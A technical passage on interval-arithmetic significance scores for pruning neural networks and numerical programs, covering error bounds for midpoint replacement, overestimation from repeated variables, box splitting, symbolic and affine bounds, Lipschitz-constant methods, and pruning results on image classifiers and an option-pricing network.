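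Riehme and Naumann also suggested replacing an insignificant value with an earlier value from the program, which they expected to cause less error than a constant. The bound does not support this expectation. A reused value can lie anywhere in the enclosure, so the error is only guaranteed to be at most S, compared with S/2 for the midpoint. In their example, both inputs lie between 1 and 36,000, and a variable equal to sin(x₁) + log(x₁x₂) enters the output with a weight of 0.1. Replacing this variable with the earlier value sin(x₁) causes an error of up to 2.10, while replacing it with the midpoint causes at most 1.15.

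### Replacing several units

The bounds for single units add up, so replacing any set of units with their midpoints changes the output by at most half the sum of their scores. The proof replaces the units one at a time, starting at the inputs and moving towards the output. At each step, the layers after the current unit are still intact, so its original interval adjoint still bounds the slope. The constants already inserted come from the enclosures, so the current unit's value still lies in its own enclosure. Each step therefore changes the output by at most S/2, and the final network does not depend on the order of replacement.

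The order matters for the proof because removing a later unit can make an earlier one more influential. Let a and b again copy an input x in [1, 2], and let y = a − b. The output is always 0, so x has an interval adjoint of [0, 0] and a score of 0, while a and b each score 1. Replacing b with 1.5 changes the output to x − 1.5 and raises x's score to 1. The original scores still bound the error of replacing any set of units in the original network, but they no longer rank the units of the pruned one, so pruning in several rounds requires a new analysis for each round.

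A threshold on individual scores does not by itself keep the total error small. Deussen and colleagues simulated the temperature at the centre of a metal rod with a heat source at one end. For short simulation times, with ε = 1, the analysis marked 95,583 operations as insignificant, almost 60% of the program. Replacing one of them changes the temperature by at most half a kelvin, but if all of them are replaced, the threshold guarantees only that the error stays below about 47,800 kelvin. The actual scores may add up to far less, but the threshold does not guarantee it. In their slides, Deussen and colleagues list the quality of the optimised program as a question for future work.

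A more useful rule is to set a limit E on the total error and remove units in order of increasing score while half the running sum of their scores stays below E. This keeps the total error below E for every input in the box. The rule may still remove fewer units than E would allow, because the sum covers the case where every replacement has its worst effect on the same input and in the same direction.

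### A score of zero

S is zero if either factor is zero. If the width is zero, the unit has the same value for every input in the box, like a ReLU that is always off. If the interval adjoint is [0, 0], the unit may vary, but no value in its enclosure changes the output. In both cases, a constant can replace the unit without changing any output over the box. This is the strongest conclusion the score supports, and it does not depend on a threshold.

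Vassiliadis and colleagues illustrate the first case with a program that adds up the powers of x, starting with x⁰. The first term scores zero because it is always 1, so the program need not compute it. In the heat simulation, Deussen and colleagues found 1,292,973 operations with a score of zero, 48% of the total. The simulation solved its equations with a general method that spent much of its time on matrix entries equal to zero. A method designed for such matrices cut the simulation from 2.7 million operations to about 161,000, of which about 1% scored zero.

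An input's score of zero can reflect the choice of box more than the network. If the box is built from the training data, as in Afghan and Naumann's work, a pixel that is black in every training image has an interval of width zero, so it scores zero whatever its weights are. The network may still respond strongly if that pixel is bright in a new image, which would lie outside the box.

A unit with no influence can still get a positive score. In the example with y = ReLU(a − b − 0.1), the input x has no effect on the output, but the enclosure of y is [0, 0.9], so y gets a score of 0.9. Overestimation can also put units in the wrong order.

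### Scores for the two-layer network

The small network from Kichler and colleagues, with both inputs in [1, 10], makes it possible to compare the bounds with actual errors. Multiplying the widths from its forward pass by the interval adjoints from its backward pass gives these scores:

| Unit | Width of enclosure | Largest slope | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 0.236 | 2.12 |
| x₂ | 9 | 0.018 | 0.16 |
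| h₁ | 1.378 | 0.742 | 1.02 |
| h₂ | 1.029 | 1.273 | 1.31 |
| h₃ | 0.492 | 0.429 | 0.21 |
| h₄ | 1.555 | 1.366 | 2.12 |

h₁ has the larger width, but h₂ scores higher because the output responds more strongly to it. In the second hidden layer, both the width and the output's response are larger for h₄, so h₃ is the natural unit to remove.

The midpoint of h₃ is 0.487. Its output weight is 0.4287, so removing h₃ adds 0.4287·0.487 ≈ 0.209 to the output's bias, which becomes 0.427. Afghan and Naumann fold midpoints into the next layer's biases in the same way. The bound on the error is 0.21/2, or about 0.105, and the largest actual error over the box is 0.103. Replacing x₂ with 5.5 as well raises the bound to 0.185 and the actual maximum to 0.175.

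Deleting a unit without a replacement is equivalent to setting it to 0, and S does not bound the effect when 0 lies outside the unit's enclosure. The enclosure of h₃ is [0.241, 0.733], and deleting it would change the output by up to 0.31, which is more than S and about three times the error of midpoint replacement.

The scores in each hidden layer add up to 2.33, the width of the output's enclosure. This must hold for h₃ and h₄ because the forward pass computes the output's width by adding the same two products of width and weight. It also holds for h₁ and h₂ because all the weights after them are positive and every ReLU is always on, so no effects cancel.

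The input scores add up to only 2.28, because the opposite effects of x₂ on h₁ and h₂ partly cancel in the backward pass but not in the forward pass. This smaller sum is the true width of the output's range. The output's range is never wider than the sum of the input scores, because one can move from any point in the box to any other by changing one input at a time.

The sum can also exceed the width of the output's enclosure. In the earlier example y = 2·ReLU(x − 1) on [0, 3], the output ranges over [0, 4], but x has a score of 3·2 = 6. The ReLU between x and the output is undecided, so the score applies the steepest slope to the whole range of x, including the part where the ReLU is off. The hidden unit ReLU(x − 1) has a width of 2 and the same largest slope, so its score is 4, which is exactly the output's width.

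Scores from different layers measure overlapping influence. Both x₁ and h₄ score about 2.12, but most of the effect of x₁ reaches the output through h₄, so the two scores are not separate shares of the output's variation. Afghan and Naumann rank the units within each layer and let the user decide how many to keep in each.

Like the derivative bounds, the ranking applies only to the network, not to the target function. The target function, ln(x₁x₂) + cos(x₁/x₂), equals about 0.54 at (1, 1) and 5.15 at (10, 10). Both values lie outside the output's enclosure of [1.369, 3.703], so the forward pass is enough to prove that the network is wrong at both points. x₂ has little effect on the network's output, consistent with its low score. But in the target function, raising x₂ from 1 to 10 with x₁ fixed at 1 increases the result by 2.76, more than 17 times the score of x₂.

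### Networks with several outputs

S is defined for a single output, but a classifier has one output for each class. Vassiliadis and colleagues add a unit's scores over all outputs, which bounds the total absolute change across them. The largest score instead bounds the change in any one output, and the two choices can rank units differently. For example, a unit that scores 0.1 for each of ten outputs ranks above a unit that scores 0.9 for one output and 0 for the rest if scores are summed (1 against 0.9), but below it if the largest score is used (0.1 against 0.9). Afghan and Naumann give the formula for one output and state no rule for combining the scores for the ten outputs of their networks.

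Vassiliadis and colleagues' tool starts every output's adjoint at 1, and they report that it obtains the summed scores in a single run. If that run makes only one backward pass, the tool scores the sum of the outputs rather than adding up the scores for each output, and a unit that raises one output and lowers another by the same amount would score zero.

A classifier also requires choosing whether to measure influence on the raw outputs of the last layer or on the softmax probabilities. The softmax depends only on the differences between the raw outputs, so adding the same amount to all ten leaves every probability unchanged. A unit that does this can have a large score for each raw output but no effect on the prediction.

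Scoring the probabilities does not solve the problem, because interval arithmetic loses the cancellation between positive and negative slopes. The slope of a probability lies between 0 and 1/4 with respect to its own raw output and between −1/4 and 0 with respect to any other. Over a wide box, the slope intervals can come close to these limits. For a unit that raises each of the ten raw outputs with a slope of 1, the backward pass then gives about [0, 0.25] + 9·[−0.25, 0] = [−2.25, 0.25], although the true slope is 0. The bound may also exceed 1, the most a probability can change.

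The difference between two raw outputs avoids both problems. Starting the backward pass with 1 at one class and −1 at another gives the interval adjoints of that difference, and a unit that feeds both outputs directly and raises them equally gets zero. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so a full analysis takes 45 backward passes instead of ten. If the network classifies an image in the box as a 3, pruning cannot change that prediction as long as the raw output for 3 exceeds that of every other digit by more than half the sum of the removed units' scores for that pair.

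## Loose bounds, wrong rankings and how to tighten them

The significance score of an input is a guaranteed upper limit on how far that input alone can move the output. A ranking compares these upper limits, and the larger limit may belong to the input with the smaller effect. This can happen in a very small network:

y = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) + 0.5·ReLU(x₂ + 2)

Both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The two copies of ReLU(x₁) are separate hidden units that always cancel, so the output does not depend on x₁. The sum x₂ + 2 lies in [1, 3], so its ReLU is always on and y equals 0.5x₂ + 1.

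| Input | Interval adjoint | Width | Score | True largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ | [0.5, 0.5] | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both scores are correct bounds, but the irrelevant input ranks first. Deussen and colleagues call this overestimation effect "artificial significance". It also occurs when the duplicates are not exact. If the second copy has a weight of −0.9 instead of −1, x₁ still scores 2, although it can change the output by only 0.1.

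The removal bound holds even when the ranking is wrong. Replacing x₂, the lowest-scoring input, with 0 causes an error of up to 0.5, as its score allows, even though removing x₁ first would have caused no error.

### When the bounds prove an order

Proving that one input has a larger effect than another requires a lower limit on the first input's effect that exceeds the second input's score. The first input's interval adjoint gives a positive lower limit if it contains only positive or only negative values. Moving the input across its whole range then changes the output by at least the range's width times the smallest absolute value in the interval adjoint, whatever the other inputs are. If the interval adjoint contains zero, the lower limit is 0.

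In the two-layer network from Kichler and colleagues, x₁ has a constant derivative of 0.236, so its effect is exactly 2.12. The score of x₂ is 0.16, which proves that x₁ ranks above x₂. In the example above, the effect of x₂ is exactly 1, but the bounds place the effect of x₁ anywhere between 0 and 2, so they don't prove which input ranks higher.

The difference between the network's outputs at two points that differ in only one input is also a lower limit on that input's effect. For f = sin(x₁·x₂), with x₁ in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], the interval adjoint of x₂ guarantees an effect of at least 0.366, which is less than x₁'s score of 0.5. But at x₁ = 1.5, moving x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the output from −0.682 to 0.682. This change of 1.36 exceeds 0.5, so x₂ has the larger effect. The limit from the interval adjoint is smaller because it holds at every value of x₁, whereas the two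 evaluations establish an effect only at x₁ = 1.5.

How often a derivative keeps its sign depends on the input and the network. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature at a time across its full range in the data and kept the others fixed. Their bounds proved that the prediction rises with weekly working hours for 98 people, with education for 58 and with age for 40, but with capital gains for only 5. In the remaining cases, the derivative may change sign, or the bounds may be too loose to rule this out. The proof would be harder if all the features varied at once.

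Depth also makes useful bounds harder to get. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, trained networks of 2 to 10 layers on handwritten digits and measured how far an image could change before their bounds could no longer determine the sign of the derivative for any pixel. This distance was unlimited with two layers and shrank steadily as the networks became deeper.

The width of a hidden unit's enclosure cannot be used to calculate a lower limit on the unit's influence, because the enclosure may include values that the unit never takes. For example, let a and b both copy the same input from [0, 1], and let the output be c = ReLU(a − b + 5). The enclosure of c is [4, 6] and the derivative of the output with respect to c is 1, so the width times the smallest derivative is 2. But c always equals 5, so replacing it with the constant 5 causes no error.

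A lower limit for a hidden unit therefore needs an inner estimate of its range, the gap between the largest and smallest values it takes on inputs actually run through the network. If these inputs miss the extremes, the estimate is smaller but the limit is still valid. Any constant that replaces the unit differs from the largest or smallest observed value by at least half the gap. If the constant comes from the enclosure, the error on the input that produced that value is at least half the gap times the smallest absolute derivative.

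In the two-layer network, h₂ is 0.368 at (1, 10) and 1.397 at (10, 1). The output's derivative with respect to h₂ is 1.273, so replacing h₂ with any constant causes an error of at least 0.65 somewhere in the box. Replacing h₁ with its midpoint causes an error of at most 0.51, so h₁ is the safer of the two to remove.

### Do networks contain repeated variables?

The order in the first example is wrong because x₁ occurs twice in the formula, which causes the dependency problem. *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models* (Ochnio and de Angelis, 2025) claims that trained fully connected networks contain no repeated variables and therefore suit interval arithmetic. If no input were repeated, the enclosures would be exact.

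Their experiment uses a network with one input t, five ReLU units and one output. They fix t and let each of the 16 weights and biases vary by up to 1 in either direction. The input occurs five times in the formula, once per hidden unit, but it is a fixed number. Each weight and bias occurs only once, so interval evaluation gives the exact range by Moore's theorem, and the claim is correct for this question.

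Ranking inputs instead fixes the weights and varies the inputs. Each input occurs once for every hidden unit it feeds, so one hidden layer is enough to cause overestimation, as the first example shows.

The claim also fails for weights once there is a second hidden layer, although Ochnio and de Angelis extend it to any number of layers. Suppose the unit a = ReLU(w·t), with t = 1 and w in [0, 1], feeds two ReLU units that each copy it, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The output is always 0, but interval evaluation gives [−1, 1], as it does for x − x, because the formula contains w twice when written out unit by unit. Ochnio and de Angelis's diagram of the computation doesn't show this repetition because it draws each layer as a single matrix operation, with each weight matrix appearing once.

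Repeated variables also distort the ranking method that Ochnio and de Angelis propose. They split one variable's range into 50 equal parts and compute an output enclosure for each part. The variable's index is 1 minus the ratio of the average width of these enclosures to the width of the enclosure for the whole range. A variable without influence should get an index of 0.

In the first example, however, x₁ gets an index of 0.65 and x₂ only 0.33. Cutting the range of x₁ removes the overestimation that x₁ causes, and this removal is included in the index as influence. Ochnio and de Angelis tested for such false positives by adding a unit that is always off. Its three parameters correctly got an index of 0, but such a unit causes no overestimation, so the test could not reveal the problem.

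### When every ReLU is undecided

A larger box leaves more ReLUs undecided. When every ReLU is undecided, every slope interval is [0, 1], and the derivative bounds depend only on the weights.

For one hidden layer, this limit follows directly from Zhang and colleagues' formulas. Each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output has a product of two weights. The interval adjoint's lower limit is the sum of all negative products, and its upper limit is the sum of all positive products, because the upper limit is computed with exactly the units that raise the derivative turned on.

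The result extends to more layers by induction. Suppose the upper and lower limits for some layer are the sums of the positive and negative path products, respectively. Multiplying the interval by [0, 1] leaves it unchanged because it already contains zero. Passing it back through a positive weight keeps the sign of every path product, and passing it through a negative weight flips every sign. The new limits are therefore the same sums taken over the longer paths. If P is the sum of the positive products and N is the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones, the largest absolute derivative in the interval adjoint is the larger of P and N.

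The trained network from Ochnio and de Angelis shows how loose this can be. With its printed weights, and without one unit whose weights are zero, it computes

y = 5 − 13·ReLU(−t − 1) − 5·ReLU(−t) + 5·ReLU(t − 2) + 13·ReLU(t − 3)

For t in [−2, 4], each of the four ReLUs is on for some values and off for others. The path products are 13, 5, 5 and 13, so the interval adjoint is [0, 36]. The true slope never exceeds 18, because two units are on only for negative t and the other two only for t above 2. The score is 6·36 = 216, but the output rises by only 46, from −18 to 28.

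The gap can be wider in larger networks. Suppose an input reaches the output through 500 undecided units, half with a path product of 1 and half with −1. The bound on the derivative's magnitude is 250, but if each unit is independently on half the time, the actual magnitude is typically about 11.

In this limit, the derivative bound doesn't depend on the biases or the data, although the data can still affect the score through the width of the enclosure. If all inputs have the same range, their ranking depends only on the weights. A sigmoid network behaves similarly on a large box, because its slope intervals approach [0, 1/4]. Each sigmoid layer then multiplies every path product by 1/4, which leaves the order of the derivative bounds within a layer unchanged.

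SynFlow, a pruning method that uses no data, also scores each weight by path products, adding up the absolute products of all paths through it. For the paths from one unit to the output, this sum is P + N. The larger of P and N is always between half of the sum and the whole sum, so in the limiting case the derivative bound contains much the same information as a path-based pruning score.

Zhang and colleagues saw their bounds approach this limit in experiments. They bounded the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change within a region. As the region grew, their bounds rose and then levelled off at the value for the worst-case combination of on and off units.

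### Cutting the box into smaller boxes

Interval splitting divides the input box into smaller boxes and analyses each separately. Smaller boxes leave fewer ReLUs undecided and give narrower enclosures.

In the first example, one cut at x₁ = 0 is enough to correct the ranking. For x₁ in [−1, 0], both copies of ReLU(x₁) are off, and for x₁ in [0, 1], both are on and their slopes cancel. A ReLU whose input interval only touches zero counts as decided here because it is linear on that interval. The interval adjoint of x₁ is therefore [0, 0] in both halves, so the score of x₁ falls from 2 to 0, while x₂ keeps its score of 1.

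We add an input's scores across boxes that divide its own range, since the input can cross several of them in a row. If the other inputs' ranges are also cut, we take the largest of these totals. For the network with the single input t, a cut at 0 gives 36 for the left half and 72 for the right, which lowers the score from 216 to 108. Further cuts at −1, 2 and 3 lower it to 18 + 5 + 0 + 5 + 18 = 46, which equals the true effect.

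Splitting works less well when a ReLU depends on several inputs. Suppose the two cancelling units are copies of ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The kink runs diagonally across the box, so cuts parallel to the axes cannot follow it. If each range is cut into N equal parts, one box in every row still contains the kink. The interval adjoint of x₁ in that box is [−1, 1] however small the box is, but the box is only 2/N wide, so the combined score of x₁ falls from 2 to 2/N, using N² analyses.

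Wang, Pei and colleagues prove in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that cutting every input range into N parts reduces the overestimation of output enclosures to at most a constant divided by N. But with d inputs, this produces Nᵈ boxes. Even two parts per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for an MNIST image, so splitting every input is feasible only for networks with few inputs.

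Deussen and colleagues tested splitting on their simulation of a heated rod, using the 161,081-operation version with the better equation solver. Their box covered initial temperatures of 280 to 300 kelvin, hot-end temperatures of 1,650 to 1,700 kelvin, and simulation times from 0 to 32. They repeatedly halved only the time range until each part was 1 wide, and analysed all 63 resulting boxes with a threshold of 1 kelvin.

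| Simulation time | Insignificant operations | Share of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 5,964 | 4% |
| 0 to 2 | 30,832 | 19% |
| 0 to 1 | 95,583 | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 71,007 | 44% |
| 2 to 3 | 51,363 | 32% |
| 3 to 4 | 39,132 | 24% |

The analysis of times from 0 to 2 found fewer than 31,000 insignificant operations, but the analysis of each half found more than 70,000. Tighter bounds explain only part of this increase, and the study does not show how much. Deussen and colleagues kept the threshold at 1 kelvin for every box, and they point out that narrower inputs lower the scores by themselves. If an operation's effect grows in proportion to the time range, halving the range halves its score even without any overestimation.

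The decline from the first row of width 1 to the last occurs because, in a short simulation, little heat reaches the centre of the rod, where the program measures the temperature. Only operations for points near the centre therefore matter.

### Tracking dependencies in the forward pass

Other methods track how the units depend on one another instead of splitting the box. Plain intervals discard this information at every layer, and the error compounds. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, illustrates this by repeatedly rotating a square by 45 degrees, which a linear layer with two units can do. Intervals can only enclose the square in an upright box, so each rotation widens the box by a factor of about 1.41. After eight rotations the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide.

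The backward pass through these linear layers is exact, so the inputs get correct scores, but the units in the eighth layer get scores 16 times too high. Comparisons between layers can therefore overrate units in late layers.

Affine arithmetic reduces these losses by writing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. An input x from [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, and x − x is 0 because the terms with e cancel. Linear layers preserve this form, but an undecided ReLU does not, so the method approximates it with a sloping band and adds a new unknown for the position within the band. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) becomes 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e′. Each of the two copies of ReLU(x₁) in the first example gets its own new unknown, so the computed bound on their difference is [−0.5, 0.5]. Plain intervals give [−1, 1], and the true value is 0. Durand describes the same construction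 under the name zonotopes and notes the drawback that later layers must carry an extra term for every undecided ReLU.

Symbolic intervals, which Wang and colleagues use in their verification tool ReluVal, express each unit's lower and upper limits as linear formulas in the inputs. In one of their examples, the hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference, with x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Plain intervals give an output enclosure of [0, 22]. Splitting the range of y in half and combining the results narrows it to [2, 20]. The symbolic formula x + 2y gives the exact range, [6, 16], without splitting. ReluVal may have to replace a formula with plain numbers when a ReLU is undecided, but Wang and colleagues report that symbolic intervals still reduced the error of the output bounds by 85.67% in their evaluation.

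The formulas take much more computation than plain limits when there are many inputs. Passing plain limits through a layer that connects 500 units to 500 others takes 250,000 multiplications per limit. Using a formula in 784 pixels for every unit raises that to 196 million.

Linear relaxations keep a linear formula even when a ReLU is undecided. If the weighted sum lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) bounds the ReLU from above, and a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 bounds it from below. Durand points out that in some popular versions the lower line depends on l and u, so a smaller box can occasionally get a looser bound than the larger box that contains it. Splitting is then not guaranteed to converge, although he finds that it works well in practice.

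Tighter forward bounds do not always improve a ranking. In a ReLU network, they change an input's score only by showing that more ReLUs are always on or always off. In the example from Wang and colleagues, plain intervals already show that all ReLUs are always on, so the input scores are correct (2 for x and 8 for y), even though the plain output enclosure is more than twice as wide as the true range. In the first example of this section, the copies of ReLU(x₁) switch between on and off within the box. No forward method can change that, so x₁ keeps its score of 2.

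### A practical test of the order

Wang and colleagues use the significance score, which they call the smear value, to choose which input to cut when ReluVal has to cut a box. ReluVal cuts the input with the largest product of width and largest absolute derivative. If an input's derivative keeps the same sign, ReluVal does not cut that input and checks only its two limits.

This use tests the ranking indirectly, because choosing a poor input leads to more cuts. Durand compared three rules on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units. The first rule cuts the widest input, and the second cuts the input with the largest smear value. The third, his own, scores each input by multiplying its width by the size of its average coefficient in the linear formulas for the output's lower and upper limits. The table shows how many analyses each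 rule needed to prove a safety property.

| Property | Widest input | Smear value | Linear coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68,467 | 16,521 | 15,289 |
| 3 | 319,306 | 209,924 | 16,140 |
| 4 | 25,906 | 2,206 | 1,828 |
| 5 | 142,637 | 29,169 | 7,023 |
| 9 | 3,055 | 3,877 | 2,395 |
| 10 | 1,331 | 217 | 335 |

The smear value beat the width alone on five of the six properties, so the derivative bounds carry useful information. The linear coefficients beat the smear value on five of the six, and needed 13 times fewer analyses on property 3. They also required no extra computation, whereas computing the smear values took 39 of the 51 seconds in one of Durand's runs. The test covers only the top choice at each cut, in networks with five inputs, and provides little evidence about the rest of the order.

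Durand's rule does not guarantee a bound. In the first example of this section, it correctly gives x₁ a value of 0 and x₂ a value of 1, since the positive and negative coefficients of x₁ cancel in the average. But the coefficients of x also cancel for y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| on [−1, 1], so the rule gives x a value of 0 even though x can change the output by 1.

### Tracking dependencies in the backward pass

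The backward pass also discards dependencies, and RecurJac, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, recovers some of them. An example shows how. Let x and z lie in [−1, 1], and let

a = ReLU(5 + x), b = ReLU(5 − x), c = ReLU(z + 2)
y = ReLU(a + b) + 2·ReLU(a + b + c − 12)

The sum a + b is always 10, so the output does not depend on x. The second ReLU of the output formula is undecided because its input equals z. The plain backward pass gives both a and b an adjoint of 1 + 2·[0, 1] = [1, 3]. The interval adjoint of x is then [1, 3] − [1, 3] = [−2, 2], and x gets a score of 4.

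Because the adjoints of a and b are certainly positive, RecurJac can substitute the formulas behind the two intervals instead of subtracting the intervals. This merges two layers of weights into one. The merged weight from x to a + b is 1 − 1 = 0, so the derivative is exactly 0. If a unit is undecided but the sign of its adjoint is certain, the algorithm can still merge the layers, because the worst-case slope, 0 or 1, is then known for each weight. If the sign is uncertain, RecurJac falls back on plain intervals.

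Zhang and colleagues report that, for a network with H layers, this takes at most H times as long as an earlier method that does not merge layers. On a 10-layer CIFAR-10 network with up to 2,048 units per layer, bounding one local Lipschitz constant took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for the earlier method. Two versions of RecurJac that start from the inputs sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but one took an hour and the other took five.

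Shi and colleagues tighten the bounds when the adjoint's sign is uncertain. If an adjoint J lies in [−1.5, 1.5] and the unit is undecided, plain intervals bound the product of J and the slope by −1.5 and 1.5, whatever J is. Shi and colleagues instead use the lines 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, which are half as far apart, and prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. Because these bounds depend on J, later steps can cancel terms. Their tool can also branch on undecided ReLUs, analysing the on and off cases separately.

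Both papers report bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, which for their choice of distance is the largest sum of absolute derivatives over all inputs. Neither paper ranks inputs, but both algorithms bound the individual derivatives as an intermediate step, and these bounds can replace an input's interval adjoint in the significance score.

The size of the box matters more than the choice of method. Shi and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of a small network with 16 inputs and hidden layers of 64 units, over boxes of a given radius around a central point. The table shows the bounds from their relaxation without branching. The last column gives the product of the layers' norms, a crude bound that ignores the box.

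| Radius | Exact value | RecurJac | Sloping lines | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 33.02 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 33.02 |
| 0.1 | not found in 1,000 s | 20.25 | 17.45 | 33.02 |
| 0.2 | not found in 1,000 s | 65.28 | 40.34 | 33.02 |

On the smallest box, all the methods that use the box are exact. At a radius of 0.2, both are worse than the crude bound. Rankings over the full range of the training data may therefore be unreliable, because a pixel that ranges from 0 to 1 has a radius of 0.5.

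The sloping lines helped more on larger networks. For a six-layer convolutional network on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, they gave an average bound of about 25,100, against 714,000 with RecurJac's relaxation and 87 million for the product of norms. Computing the bound with sloping lines took 137 seconds per image. For a network of the same depth on CIFAR-10, the bound was still above a million. Exact values cannot feasibly be computed for networks of this size, so the remaining overestimation is unknown. In 2022 Shi and colleagues found it difficult to scale their method to networks with tens of convolutional layers.

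Even these methods fail on the first example of this section, because the two copies of ReLU(x₁) feed the output directly and each has a slope in [0, 1]. Branching on the hidden units does not help if the bounds of the other units stay the same, as in the procedure Shi and colleagues describe, because the branches then include a case where one copy is on and the other is off, which no input produces. Splitting the input range at x₁ = 0 excludes that case, because on each side of the split both copies are on or both are off.

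### Exact computation

An exact method must rule out every such impossible combination. According to Shi and colleagues, Jordan and Dimakis do this with mixed-integer programming, which searches over on and off states subject to the network's equations. Their program, LipMIP, finds the exact local Lipschitz constant of networks with up to tens of units. In Shi and colleagues' comparison on a network with hidden layers of 32 units, LipMIP found a value of 12.13 in 16 seconds, while the sloping lines gave 12.28 in 7 seconds.

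An exact method that is stopped early can give a much looser bound than an approximate one. With 64 units per layer, LipMIP had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound at that point was 102.6. The sloping lines with branching gave an upper bound of 16.3 in under 14 seconds.

No algorithm is likely to remove this obstacle in general. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that finding the largest sum of absolute derivatives is NP-complete even with one hidden layer. The sum makes the problem hard because the combination of on and off units that maximises one input's derivative may reduce another's. Finding the best compromise is equivalent to Max-Cut, a known hard problem about dividing a graph in two. For a single derivative with one hidden layer, the largest value is the larger of P and N if the units can be on or off in any combination.

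### Tighter bounds and the removal of hidden units

The removal bound stays valid for inputs when the derivative bounds are tightened, because changing an input gives another point in the box. For hidden units, tighter derivative bounds can invalidate it. In the earlier example y = ReLU(a − b − 0.1), where a and b both copy an input x from [1, 2], a method that tracks dependencies assigns a score of 0 to a, although replacing a with 1.5 changes the output by up to 0.4.

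Splitting has the same effect. If the range of x is cut into 20 parts, plain intervals show that the ReLU is off in every part, so the score of a is always 0. These scores justify replacing a with a separate constant in each part, but not with one constant for the whole box. The optimised program that Deussen and colleagues sketch respects this limit, because it first checks the simulation time and then runs code made for that time range.

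To justify a single constant for the whole box, the analysis must treat the hidden unit as an extra input that can take any value in its enclosure, independently of the other units. It can still track the dependencies among the rest. Each hidden unit needs a separate analysis, which means 1,000 for the MNIST network, whereas the plain backward pass covers all the units at once. To remove several units together, the analysis must treat them all as independent, and each additional unit loses some of the dependencies that made the bounds tighter.

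## Evidence from pruning networks

If significance scores rank hidden units well, removing the lowest-ranked units should reduce a network's accuracy only slightly. Two studies from Uwe Naumann's group at RWTH Aachen University tested this, one on image classifiers and one on a network that prices financial options. Both removed most of the hidden units with little loss of accuracy, but neither tested whether another ranking would have worked as well.

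### Image classifiers

Afghan and Naumann trained one network on each of four datasets: MNIST, a version of MNIST with rotated digits, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each network had two hidden layers of 500 sigmoid units. They analysed each network once, over the box that spans its training data, and removed the lowest-ranked units by midpoint replacement.

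The table shows the share of test images that the networks misclassified after losing a given share of their 1,000 hidden units. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would give 0.9.

| Dataset | 0% | 50% | 75% | 80% | 90% | 90%, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
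| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The results before retraining are more informative, because retraining can compensate for a bad choice of units. On MNIST, the error stayed at 0.02 with three quarters of the hidden units removed. Rounding could hide a small increase, since 0.02 on 10,000 test images covers anything from about 150 to 250 mistakes. On all four datasets, the error rose far more between 80% and 90% of units removed than it had up to 80%.

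Retraining the smallest MNIST network brought its error back to 0.02. Afghan and Naumann report that some pruned networks ended up with lower error than the originals on rotated MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the originals had not finished learning. With a quarter of the units removed, retraining cut the training error on rotated MNIST from 0.09 to 0.003. The study includes no result for an unpruned network with the same extra training, so the gain may have nothing to do with pruning.

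After retraining, the error also depended very little on how many units had been removed. On rotated MNIST, it was 0.10 with either 25% or 80% of the units removed. The choice of which units to remove may therefore not matter much either.

CIFAR-10 is the hardest of the four datasets, and its results are the least useful. The unpruned network misclassified almost half the test images, while *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports accuracies of about 95% on CIFAR-10. Afghan and Naumann observe that the second hidden layer contributed little to the CIFAR-10 network. Half the hidden units were therefore easy to remove, and pruning with a poor ranking might have removed enough of them.

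They also pruned the inputs. On the three datasets with 784 inputs, the error stayed flat at first as they removed low-scoring pixels, then rose steeply. On CIFAR-10 they could remove a few hundred of the 3,072 inputs. Some of the removable pixels on MNIST can be found without a sophisticated ranking, because they are black in every training image.

### An option-pricing network

Kichler and colleagues pruned a network that approximates a slow financial simulation, and presented the work in June 2024 at PASC, a conference on scientific computing. The network estimates the price of an option on a basket of seven securities from their current prices. It began with six hidden layers of 128 units. After repeated rounds of scoring, pruning and retraining, the layers had 3, 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2 units, a total of 13, down from 768. This leaves 45 of about 83,000 weights.

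Traders need the option's price and also its derivatives. The first derivatives, called deltas, measure how the price responds to each security, and the second derivatives, called gammas, measure how the deltas change. Kichler and colleagues report R², the share of variation that the network reproduces, for all three:

| Quantity | Large network | Pruned, retrained on prices | Then trained on the large network's derivatives | Then trained on the pricing model's derivatives |
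|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |
| First derivatives | 0.9987 | 0.9967 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
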